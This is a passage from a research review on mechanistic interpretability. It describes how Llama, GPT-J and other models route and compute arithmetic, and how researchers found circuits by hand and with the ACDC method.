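Because a subgraph that can do the task may not match how the intact model does it, Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the full model. Blocking the last token's attention to earlier tokens in layer 15 alone hurt performance on every type of sum they tried, and blocking it in layer 16 hurt performance on all but two. The full model still had 98.8% accuracy on three-number addition after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers.

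*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) provides stronger evidence from two-number addition in the same model. Copying the last token's vector from one sum into another never transferred the answer up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17 on. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but removing it from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero. Yan counts layers from one, so layer 17 is the layer that Mamidanna and colleagues call 16, and two different methods put the end of the transfer there.

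Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined the remaining heads one by one, to get a reference for judging AI agents' explanations of the circuit. They used 99 prompts that the model answers correctly:

| Head | Number it attends to | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16.21 | First | 19.2% |
| 15.13 | Second | 37.4% |
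| 15.3 | Third | 74.7% |

Replacing head 16.21's output with its output from a prompt with a different first number made the model give that other prompt's answer 98.0% of the time. The third number has backup routes, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small have backups. Removing head 15.31 alone left accuracy at 98.0%. With 15.3 already removed, also removing 15.31 lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%, and removing 16.1 too lowered it to 12.1%.

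### Where the account stops working

The same subgraph scored 0.995 on "A − B − C" but only 0.312 on "A − B + C", which Llama-3-8B itself gets right less than 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B can solve these problems, and the subgraph scored 0.967 on them in that model. Multiplication was harder, with scores of 0.710 in Llama-3-8B and 0.503 in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the finding in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that six heads are enough for Llama-3-8B's two-number addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20.

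The subgraph's score depends even more on the prompt's wording. It scored 1.000 on "The sum of A and B is", but 0.005 on a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.001 on a short Python program, although the full model answered at least 99.8% of both kinds of prompt correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs further components to understand the text of such prompts.

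Older models fit less well. The best subgraph for Pythia-6.9B scored 0.620 on two-number addition and needed seven transfer layers, while the best for GPT-J scored 0.647 and needed eight. GPT-J's transfer layers were 9 to 16, which largely overlap with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues found. The method also assumes that each number is a single token, which rules out models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

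### Partial results at the last token

If the model combines the numbers only at the last token, any intermediate result must also appear there. Khan and colleagues looked for one in the MLP at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B. Removing this MLP lowers accuracy to 73.7%, but its output showed no clear sign of A + B, A + C or B + C when read through the logit lens. The model may add all three numbers without an intermediate sum, or it may store one in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal.

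Expressions with brackets may work differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions such as "3 + (6 − 2) =" in Qwen2.5-14B. They copied vectors from the model's run into a second prompt to see which number the model would read from them. The operands were readable only at their own positions, while the intermediate result (4 here) and the final result were readable only at the last token, from about layer 31. For some expressions, the intermediate result faded from the later layers as the final one appeared, which suggests that the model computes the final result from the intermediate one. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that in LLaMA 3.2-3B the intermediate result became the logit lens's top token on 63.6% of prompts, always just after an MLP in layers 16 to 27.

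## How the late layers compute the result

Once the operands have reached the last token, the MLPs there compute the answer, but researchers disagree about how. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models have no real procedure for arithmetic, only many neurons that each follow a crude rule about numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models place numbers on circles and add them by adding angles. Both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't disagree simply because they studied different models.

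### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts such as "226 - 68 =", without worked examples, and analysed only those the model answered correctly. Operands and results were between 0 and 1,000, which makes each a single token in Llama-3-8B, their main model.

Activation patching showed the layout that Stolfo and colleagues had described, with a few attention heads feeding MLPs at the last token. Replacing everything outside this circuit with its average activation gave a faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. This score can be high even when the model gets the sum wrong, because it divides the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token, before the usual rescaling from 0 to 1. For example, a right answer with a logit of 19 against a top logit of 20 gets 0.95 before rescaling.

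The team also trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. The classifiers succeeded only at the last token and only from layer 16 on, where the circuit consists only of MLPs. Patching the neurons of those MLPs one at a time showed that very few mattered. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation only.

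To see what each neuron does, the team plotted its activation against the two operands and projected its output weights onto the vocabulary, much as Hanna and colleagues had done for the neurons that favour later years. Many of the plots showed a pattern that a person can describe. Some neurons respond when a number lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a particular remainder on division or has particular digits, and a few when the two operands are equal. The team calls each such rule a heuristic. Neurons that respond to a single operand often write information that later layers use, while those that respond to both tend to raise the logits of the answers that fit the rule.

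### Following 226 − 68

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On the prompt "226 - 68 =", it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of the thirty other numbers in the range, so it can't single out 158.

Several such rules together can. In the table below, rule A comes from the real neuron, and rules B and C are invented. Each rule adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it.

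| Candidate answer | A: result from 150 to 180 | B: result ends in 8 | C: result from 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 170 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules. The real model combines many more neurons, each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics". The rules cover sums that the model may never have seen, so the model isn't looking up memorised sums. It also doesn't use the method children learn at school.

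### Removing the heuristics

An automated procedure matched a neuron to a rule when the prompts that activate the neuron most had an overlap above 0.6 with the prompts that the rule predicts. It classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers). The team drew up the list of rules by looking at the plots, and a longer list would match more neurons, so the 91% is weaker evidence than the experiments that removed neurons.

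One experiment zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still support the right answer, and partly because some neurons miss cases that their heuristic should cover. The other experiment removed the neurons that best fit the heuristics relevant to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from irrelevant heuristics, so the classification predicts which neurons a particular sum depends on.

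To find out why Llama-3-8B still gets some sums wrong, the researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong, so a lack of applicable heuristics doesn't seem to explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly higher when the model was right. This finding comes close to restating the failure, since it doesn't explain why the neurons contribute less for some sums.

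Pythia's training checkpoints show that the heuristics did not replace an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons of the final mechanism already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each earlier checkpoint the team tested. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

### Waves in the number tokens

The trigonometric account builds on earlier work by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% right, then used the logit lens to see which numbers each layer's output favoured. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 raised those of numbers ending in 8, like the correct answer, 108. Most MLPs also favoured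 numbers close to 108.

Fourier analysis splits patterns like these into waves. A wave of period 2 peaks at every second number, so it can mark the even ones, and a wave of period 10 can mark the numbers that end in 8. A wave with a period of several hundred is a single broad hump, which gives the rough size of the answer. The short waves here had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

The team then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers or both. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

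| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The model's errors fit this interpretation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model typically got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

The waves come from pretraining on ordinary text, since the number embeddings of several pretrained models already contain them. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy on the sums when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with pretrained embeddings and random weights elsewhere.

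Nikankin and colleagues object that extra training on sums may have changed the mechanism, and that Fourier features are only part of what a model uses. Zhou and colleagues partly answer the first objection by finding the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2 without further training, when the prompts contained four worked examples. The split in roles between MLPs and attention may be less general, since Yan found that Llama-3-8B could do without its late attention layers.

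### A number as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark put these pieces into one formula. They model the residual vector at the token for a number *a* as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine for one period give a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and *C* is a fitted matrix that maps the nine numbers in the brackets into the residual stream. With one circle, a number's position would climb steadily while going round and round, which is a helix. With four circles, the number 37 is at 7 on the clock with ten hours, at 2 on the one with five, at "odd" on the one with two and at 37 on the one with a hundred. The linear part also records 37.

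A helix can fit the number vectors well without the model using it, so the researchers tested its role by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, inserted the fitted vector for *a* at that number's token, and measured how much the logit of *a* + *b* rose. At the best layer, the actual vector raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. The nine directions in which the vectors vary most, a strong general-purpose baseline, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not have this effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the vector hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole vector.

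The helix captures only part of what GPT-J represents about a number, because the general-purpose summary did better on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0.

### Adding on a clock

Two numbers on a clock can be added by adding their angles. On a clock of period 10, each step is 36 degrees. To add 7 and 5:

1. 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, and 5 is at 180 degrees.
2. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72.
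3. 72 degrees is position 2, the last digit of 12.

A network stores cosines and sines, not angles, but it can add angles with the school identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Cos 252° is −0.31, sin 252° is −0.95, cos 180° is −1 and sin 180° is 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of 0.95, which is the point at 72°.

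This clock can't distinguish 12 from 2 or 22, but a clock of period 100 can. It puts the sum, 12, at 43.2 degrees, with 2 and 22 each 36 degrees away. In a simplified readout, each clock scores a candidate by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum.

| Candidate | Clock of period 10 | Clock of period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
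| 22 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 17 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Researchers first found the method in tiny models trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they learn circular representations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then described how the models add angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock and found that some of these models use a different one, the Pizza.

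### Clocks inside GPT-J

The evidence that GPT-J works this way comes from sums of two numbers below 100, 80.5% of which it gets right. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its work at the last token into three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring in the helices of *a* and *b*.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 read those helices and write the helix of *a* + *b*. Most of their effect on the answer passes through later components.
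3. MLPs 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

At some layers, the nine-number helix of *a* + *b* described the vector at the last token better than a general summary with 27 dimensions. With all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons mean-ablated, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. The inputs to the remaining neurons are periodic in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of the performance.

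GPT-J's mistakes look like clock errors too. Among its wrong numeric answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A period-10 signal would explain both, since it raises the logits for 2 and 22 as much as the logit for 12. Answers 10 too low are probably more common because the model's logits are generally higher for smaller numbers. Failing to carry a 1 into the tens explains the low answers less well, because they were no more common on sums that require a carry.

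Nobody has yet isolated the central step, the computation that turns the helices of *a* and *b* into the helix of *a* + *b*. Kantamneni and Tegmark guess that MLPs 14 to 18 use the identities above, but they could not find this in the model. The helix of *a* + *b* also explains less of what Llama-3.1-8B does, although that model represents the operands in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently.

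### Two accounts of the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp, a heuristic camp and a third line of work on how models represent numbers. The first two camps are not sharply separated. For example, a neuron that responds when the result leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 5 can be described either as a heuristic or as a reader of the period-5 clock.

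The heuristics account also needs something like the clocks, because a neuron can follow a rule about the result only if its input contains information about the result or if it can compute the relevant property from the two operands. The helix describes the input to which the neurons apply their rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reaches a similar view. It reports that models process the units, tens and hundreds of a number in separate circuits, and suggests that heuristic neurons are rough single-neuron versions of steps in those circuits. That suggestion rests on a small qualitative study, which the paper calls preliminary.

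Neurons that respond to a range of results are harder to explain with waves than neurons that respond to a remainder. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so a neuron that responds only between 150 and 180 must combine this wave with the linear part or with longer waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark would not have seen this problem, because their sums never exceed 198. They also note that the top neurons reported for Llama-3-8B have different patterns from those they found in GPT-J.

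The two accounts differ about order. A bag of heuristics is unordered, whereas in the Clock one group of layers builds the sum and another reads it. The evidence slightly favours an ordered process, even in the heuristics study, where neurons that respond to one operand often prepare information for later layers. But evidence of this ordering is far from evidence that a model multiplies sines and cosines. The two accounts probably describe the same neurons at different levels in GPT-J, but this is less certain for Llama-3-8B.

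Even a single model may use different mechanisms for different sums. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, patched the attention heads of Gemma-2-2b on sums with one to eight digits per number. The important heads differed between sums of two equally long numbers, sums with a single-digit number, and all other sums. They did not patch the MLPs, so they tested how the model gathers the digits but not whether it combines them differently.

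### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

The attention route that works for "A + B + C =" in Llama-3-8B fails almost completely on word problems and Python code, but the same neurons could still compute the result in all three formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, short stories and code. For each format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onward, then selected those that ranked highly in all three.

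The overlap was largest among the top 50 to 100 or so neurons per layer and shrank when lower-ranked ones were included. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and mean-ablating every other neuron in the late MLPs nearly matched the full model's score. Performance fell quickly as shared neurons were removed, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These experiments left the early layers and all the attention heads intact, so the models could still process each format differently.

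They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from a different circuit.

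The correction rate shows that the neurons carry the result in every format, but not that they calculate it in the same way, because activations copied from late layers may already contain the finished answer. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable across formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats (53.9% for addition), although the sets usually overlapped a lot. Most of the labels concerned the result rather than the operands, as one would expect from neurons that read a finished sum.

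### Carrying as a continuous quantity

Models such as Qwen split numbers into digits and write a sum one digit at a time from the left, so they must compute the carry into a column before writing any of the digits to its right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential for each column. It adds up the digits in each column to the right and divides the total by 10 for the nearest column, by 100 for the next, and so on:

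$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{\,j}}$$

Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits *j* columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Their proposal is that the model holds a noisy estimate of this potential and rounds it down. If $\delta$ is the part of the potential after the decimal point and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, the chance of an error is

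$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The best fit to the data was a $\sigma$ of about 0.05. At a potential of 1.51, an error is then almost impossible. At 1.97, noise of 0.03 is enough to push the estimate over 2, which happens about 27% of the time, and the digit comes out one too high.

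The off-by-one errors did cluster around whole numbers, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. This is good evidence that the errors come from carrying, but weaker evidence that they come from noise on a continuous signal. A model that looked only one or two columns to the right would also make errors mainly near whole numbers, because that is where the carry depends on columns further to the right.

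Wen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (probes) on the final layer to predict the current column's total and the carry potential. When the model's digit disagreed with both probes, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, combining the true carry with the estimated column total gave 96.0%, while combining the true column total with the estimated carry gave only 90.5%. The model's information about the current column is therefore more accurate than its information about the carry.

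Their causal test is less convincing. They pushed final-layer vectors along the line from typical cases of "4 with a carry of 1" to typical cases of "5 with a carry of 2", and the output switched from 4 to 5. Vectors near the boundary switched after a smaller push. But a push towards vectors that produce a 5 should favour 5 whether or not the model represents a carry. They acknowledge that they have not located the computation in a circuit.

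### Errors in multiplication

The noise model does not carry over to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. On two-digit numbers, the formula fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B worse than a flat line.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. In the highest columns of the largest products, most errors were off by one, as in addition. The parity effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model, but the Llama and Gemma models did so badly on the task that a pattern might not show. The effect fits a period-2 signal that survives when the exact digit is lost, but Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so the link to Fourier features is a conjecture.

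A small network trained for multiplication gives the clearest view of a carry so far. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. With a space between digits, the best one got 89% of the products exactly right, compared with 1% without spaces. The space before each answer digit seems to give the network an extra position to prepare that digit. In the middle layers, the vectors at this position lie on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry.

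Replacing this vector with one from a problem with a different carry changed the digit in one middle column to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases, even though the last layer could still read everything else. In another test with other carry differences, the digit shifted as predicted in at least 95% of cases. The effect was only partial for some neighbouring columns. The patched problems had matching column sums, so the vector could hold the digit's full total rather than the carry alone. Satariyan and colleagues see their result as complementing the heuristics account, since large pretrained models never trained on a format with a free position for each carry.

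### Changing a digit and its carry together

Dalton (2026) argues in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that if a circuit really adds, changing a digit inside it should also change the carry it produces and leave the rest of the sum intact. According to Dalton, no published representation or circuit for addition passes this test, and most studies don't consider carries at all.

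Dalton's own attempts on Olmo-3-7B, an open model with several released training stages, also failed. Probes could read the carries from the activations, but pushing activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Dalton therefore tried two kinds of patching between problems with opposite incoming carries, chosen so that only one answer digit should change. A learned patch produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5% at the final stage. Copying whole activations at eight tokens in layer 27 produced it in none of 64 cases. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places or assumed the wrong form of carry, so the failures do not rule out a usable carry signal.

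Yan's edits to Llama-3-8B come closest to answering the objection. Yan found directions at the last token that change one digit of a three-digit sum, for example turning 423 into 453. The direction for a given digit depends on the neighbouring higher digit. A direction learned on sums with one hundreds digit mostly failed on sums with other hundreds digits, but it worked on them after a learned rotation. Random rotations did not help.

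These edits act on a finished sum, though, and replacing one of its digits never creates a carry. Changing an operand before the model adds does update the whole answer, as Khan and colleagues found when they replaced the output of a single head in the same model. But the model then redoes the addition with the new inputs, which produces any carry automatically. Dalton's test requires a change after the operands are set and before the sum is finished.

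In models that write digits from the left, such a test also has to come early. When Qwen3-4B writes a digit, the previous digit already includes the carry from the current column. Wen and colleagues applied their pushes as the model wrote a digit, so they could change that digit but not correct the one before it.

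## The labour of finding circuits by hand, and how much of it is automated

Researchers found the circuits for indirect objects, greater-than and arithmetic by following much the same steps. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists three of them. First, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or single neurons. Third, they patch one part after another to remove those the behaviour doesn't need. They still have to work out what the remaining parts do, and they usually repeat the cycle with different prompts or a finer division of the model.

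### What a manual study involved

The docstring circuit, from 2023, is a good example of this work because its discoverers also described their false starts. They wanted a behaviour that a four-layer attention-only transformer had learned and a three-layer one had not, so they searched a Python code dataset for text that only the larger model predicted well. They found docstrings, the notes in which programmers describe a function's arguments. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", its docstring often describes them in that order, one per line, so "files" should follow the line about "size". The four-layer model predicted the correct argument about 75% of the time.

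The model could solve the first prompts by looking up "size" in the function's definition and copying the argument after it, by counting the lines, or by favouring names that the docstring hadn't used yet. The researchers were fairly sure that it used at least the first two methods, and they wanted to study only the first, so they added extra arguments to the definition, which made the other methods give wrong answers. The model's accuracy on the new prompts was only 56%.

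They then wrote three kinds of counterfactual prompt. One replaced the right answer in the definition, another replaced the arguments before it, and the third replaced the arguments already listed in the docstring. For each kind, they patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the missing information travelled, then patched every head to see which ones moved it. They ran nearly all the experiments in both directions (noising and denoising).

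Each head that stood out needed its own explanation and test. Head 1.4 attended to the preceding token in one part of the prompt and acted as an induction head in another, so the researchers built short sequences of random words to see which tokens triggered which behaviour. The same head also attended more to the latest docstring line than to earlier ones. The positional information for this came mainly from head 0.4, whose attention to the first token shrinks as the text gets longer. Swapping the position embeddings, the more obvious source, changed almost nothing. The researchers also replaced the word "param" with "arg", expecting the change to be harmless, and got confusing results because the model treats "param" specially.

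The resulting circuit of eight heads chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% for guessing. Adding three heads raised the figure to 58%, slightly better than the whole model, which has some heads that hurt its performance. The researchers listed several leads they had not followed.

A researcher at Redwood Research, quoted in a 2022 announcement, described the work as a loop. Researchers notice something odd, form a vague idea of what a part does, design a test, and find that the idea was partly right and partly wrong. By this account, a hunch is often easy to form, but a test that is too crude may reject one that is correct but incomplete. Some mistakes meant redoing much more than one test. For example, the team studying the names task had to replace the reference prompts behind all its ablations after it noticed its averaging mistake.

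### Counting the model runs

The papers on these circuits describe path patching in detail but don't say how many times they ran the model. A rough estimate is possible from the algorithm. For each pair of prompts, one path-patching step needs two runs to save the activations, and these serve for every sender. It then needs two more runs for each sender head. With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as senders and 200 pairs of prompts, this gives:

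$$200 \times (2 + 2 \times 144) = 58{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

This estimate covers one receiver, or one group of receivers patched together. Wang and colleagues needed at least seven of these steps to trace the circuit for names: the logits, the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, the induction heads' keys, and the logits again after removing the name movers. Seven steps take at most about 400,000 runs. This is an upper limit because receivers in early layers have fewer heads before them.

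This takes little computing in GPT-2 small, because the model is small, the prompts are short and a researcher can run many at once. The slow part was deciding what to run next. Compute matters more in larger models. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need about 2 million runs for the same step, and each run would take far more computing.

### How long it took

The main accounts of the circuits don't say how long the work took. The closest thing to a figure is in the post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, where Nanda called a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, "a many month manual slog". Nanda co-authored the study but was neither a main contributor nor the main adviser, and gave no breakdown. There is also a figure for a single step, finding the prompts that fool the model by repeating both names, which took a member of the indirect-object team about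 an hour of thought.

Redwood's plans for REMIX, a programme it advertised in late 2022, suggest how long it expected such work to take. The programme would have 30 to 50 people studying behaviours of language models in parallel, mostly in GPT-2 small. Participants were to stay for at least a month, and team leaders for about two. The first week was for training, with its last day set aside for replicating some of the indirect-object results. These plans don't show how long the work actually took, and replicating a result is much quicker than finding it.

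Wang and colleagues skipped several checks for lack of time and took only a first look at GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but some of these attended to neither name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

### The same tools on a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is the main test of whether the manual approach works on much larger models. It examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of questions on school and professional subjects, and focuses on how the model gets from identifying the right answer's text to producing its letter. Smaller models in the family can't do this. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, but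 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The largest version got 68% on letters and 65% on text.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the direct contributions of all 5,200 heads and MLPs together instead of patching them one by one. Because the logits are a sum of these contributions, they needed to run the model only once on each of 128 prompts. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions.

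The most interesting heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Others attend about equally to all four letters, or mostly to one fixed letter regardless of the answer. One head in layer 24 has a small direct effect but a large total effect, because it uses information from the text of the right answer to steer the heads that select the letter. This resembles how S-inhibition heads steer name movers in GPT-2 small.

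The team then tried to work out what the letter-picking heads represent. The heads' queries and keys could be compressed to three dimensions without loss, and in that space the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by replacing the letters with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. The compressed version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what it encodes is specific to A, B, C and D. They also tried the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, but learned little about the heads because the model did that task poorly even without compression.

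The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why. They also traced mainly the last part of the circuit and did not study how the model knows the answers. Nanda concluded that the method did not break at this scale, although the engineering was painful, and that small models are probably about as messy. If so, the messiness is better studied in small models, where experiments are faster.

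### The main circuits found by hand

The table lists the best-documented hand-found circuits.

| Behaviour | Model | Size of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | GPT-2 small | 26 heads |
| Picking the right name | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Picking a later year | GPT-2 small | 7 heads, 4 MLPs |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
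| Saying what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |
| Completing a docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | 8 heads |
| Choosing an answer's letter | Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads, 13 MLPs (final stage only) |
| Adding three numbers | Llama-3-8B | 10 components |

The circuit sizes are not strictly comparable, since each team set its own threshold for including a component. Counts can also differ for the same circuit. Haklay and colleagues, who collected six of these circuits to test AI agents, list 18 heads for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, leaving out the eight backup name movers from the original 26. For the greater-than circuit they list eight heads, one more than the original search found.

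### ACDC: pruning connections automatically

Repeated patching is the most mechanical part of the work, so researchers automated it first. Arthur Conmy, a member of the team that studied the name task, built an early version at Redwood. *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* describes how the program starts at the last token and patches every direct connection into it from earlier heads and MLPs. It keeps a connection if patching it changes the logit difference by more than a threshold, then repeats the test on the components it has kept. On the name task, it found the name movers and one route through the induction mechanism, but only one of the four S-inhibition heads.

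The published method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), removes connections instead of adding them:

1. A researcher supplies the prompts, a counterfactual for each one, a division of the model into components, and a threshold $\tau$.
2. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and visits the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection's value with its value on the counterfactual prompt. It then measures how far the output has moved from the full model's output, using KL divergence.
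4. If the distance grows by less than $\tau$, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection and tries the next one.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of it and $e$ for the connection under test, the rule for removing $e$ is:

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand, so by the standard of their work ACDC included no wrong connections. The 68 covered all five types of component in the hand-found circuit, but they made up about a quarter of the 262 connections in the ACDC team's version of that circuit. Some of the connections ACDC left out may be superfluous.

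### What ACDC misses

A threshold on single connections works badly when many parts each do a little. Conmy gives the example of five heads that each add 1 to the output, with a threshold of 2. No single head reaches the threshold, so the search finds nothing, although together the heads produce the whole behaviour. The published version has the same weakness because it compares each cut only with the state just before it, so five losses of 1 can all pass the test and add up to a loss of 5. Redwood's early attempts to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" turned up a huge number of small effects of this kind.

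Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If either of two heads can supply the answer, ACDC can remove the first one it tests without changing the output, but must then keep the second. The order of the search therefore determines which head it keeps. The ACDC paper reports one case in which changing the order affected the results.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When the score was the logit difference, it never recovered the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds, which keep many more connections.

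The choice of score and replacement value can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The team ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections in the hand-found circuits from the rest. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | The task's own score, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
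|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Later years | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

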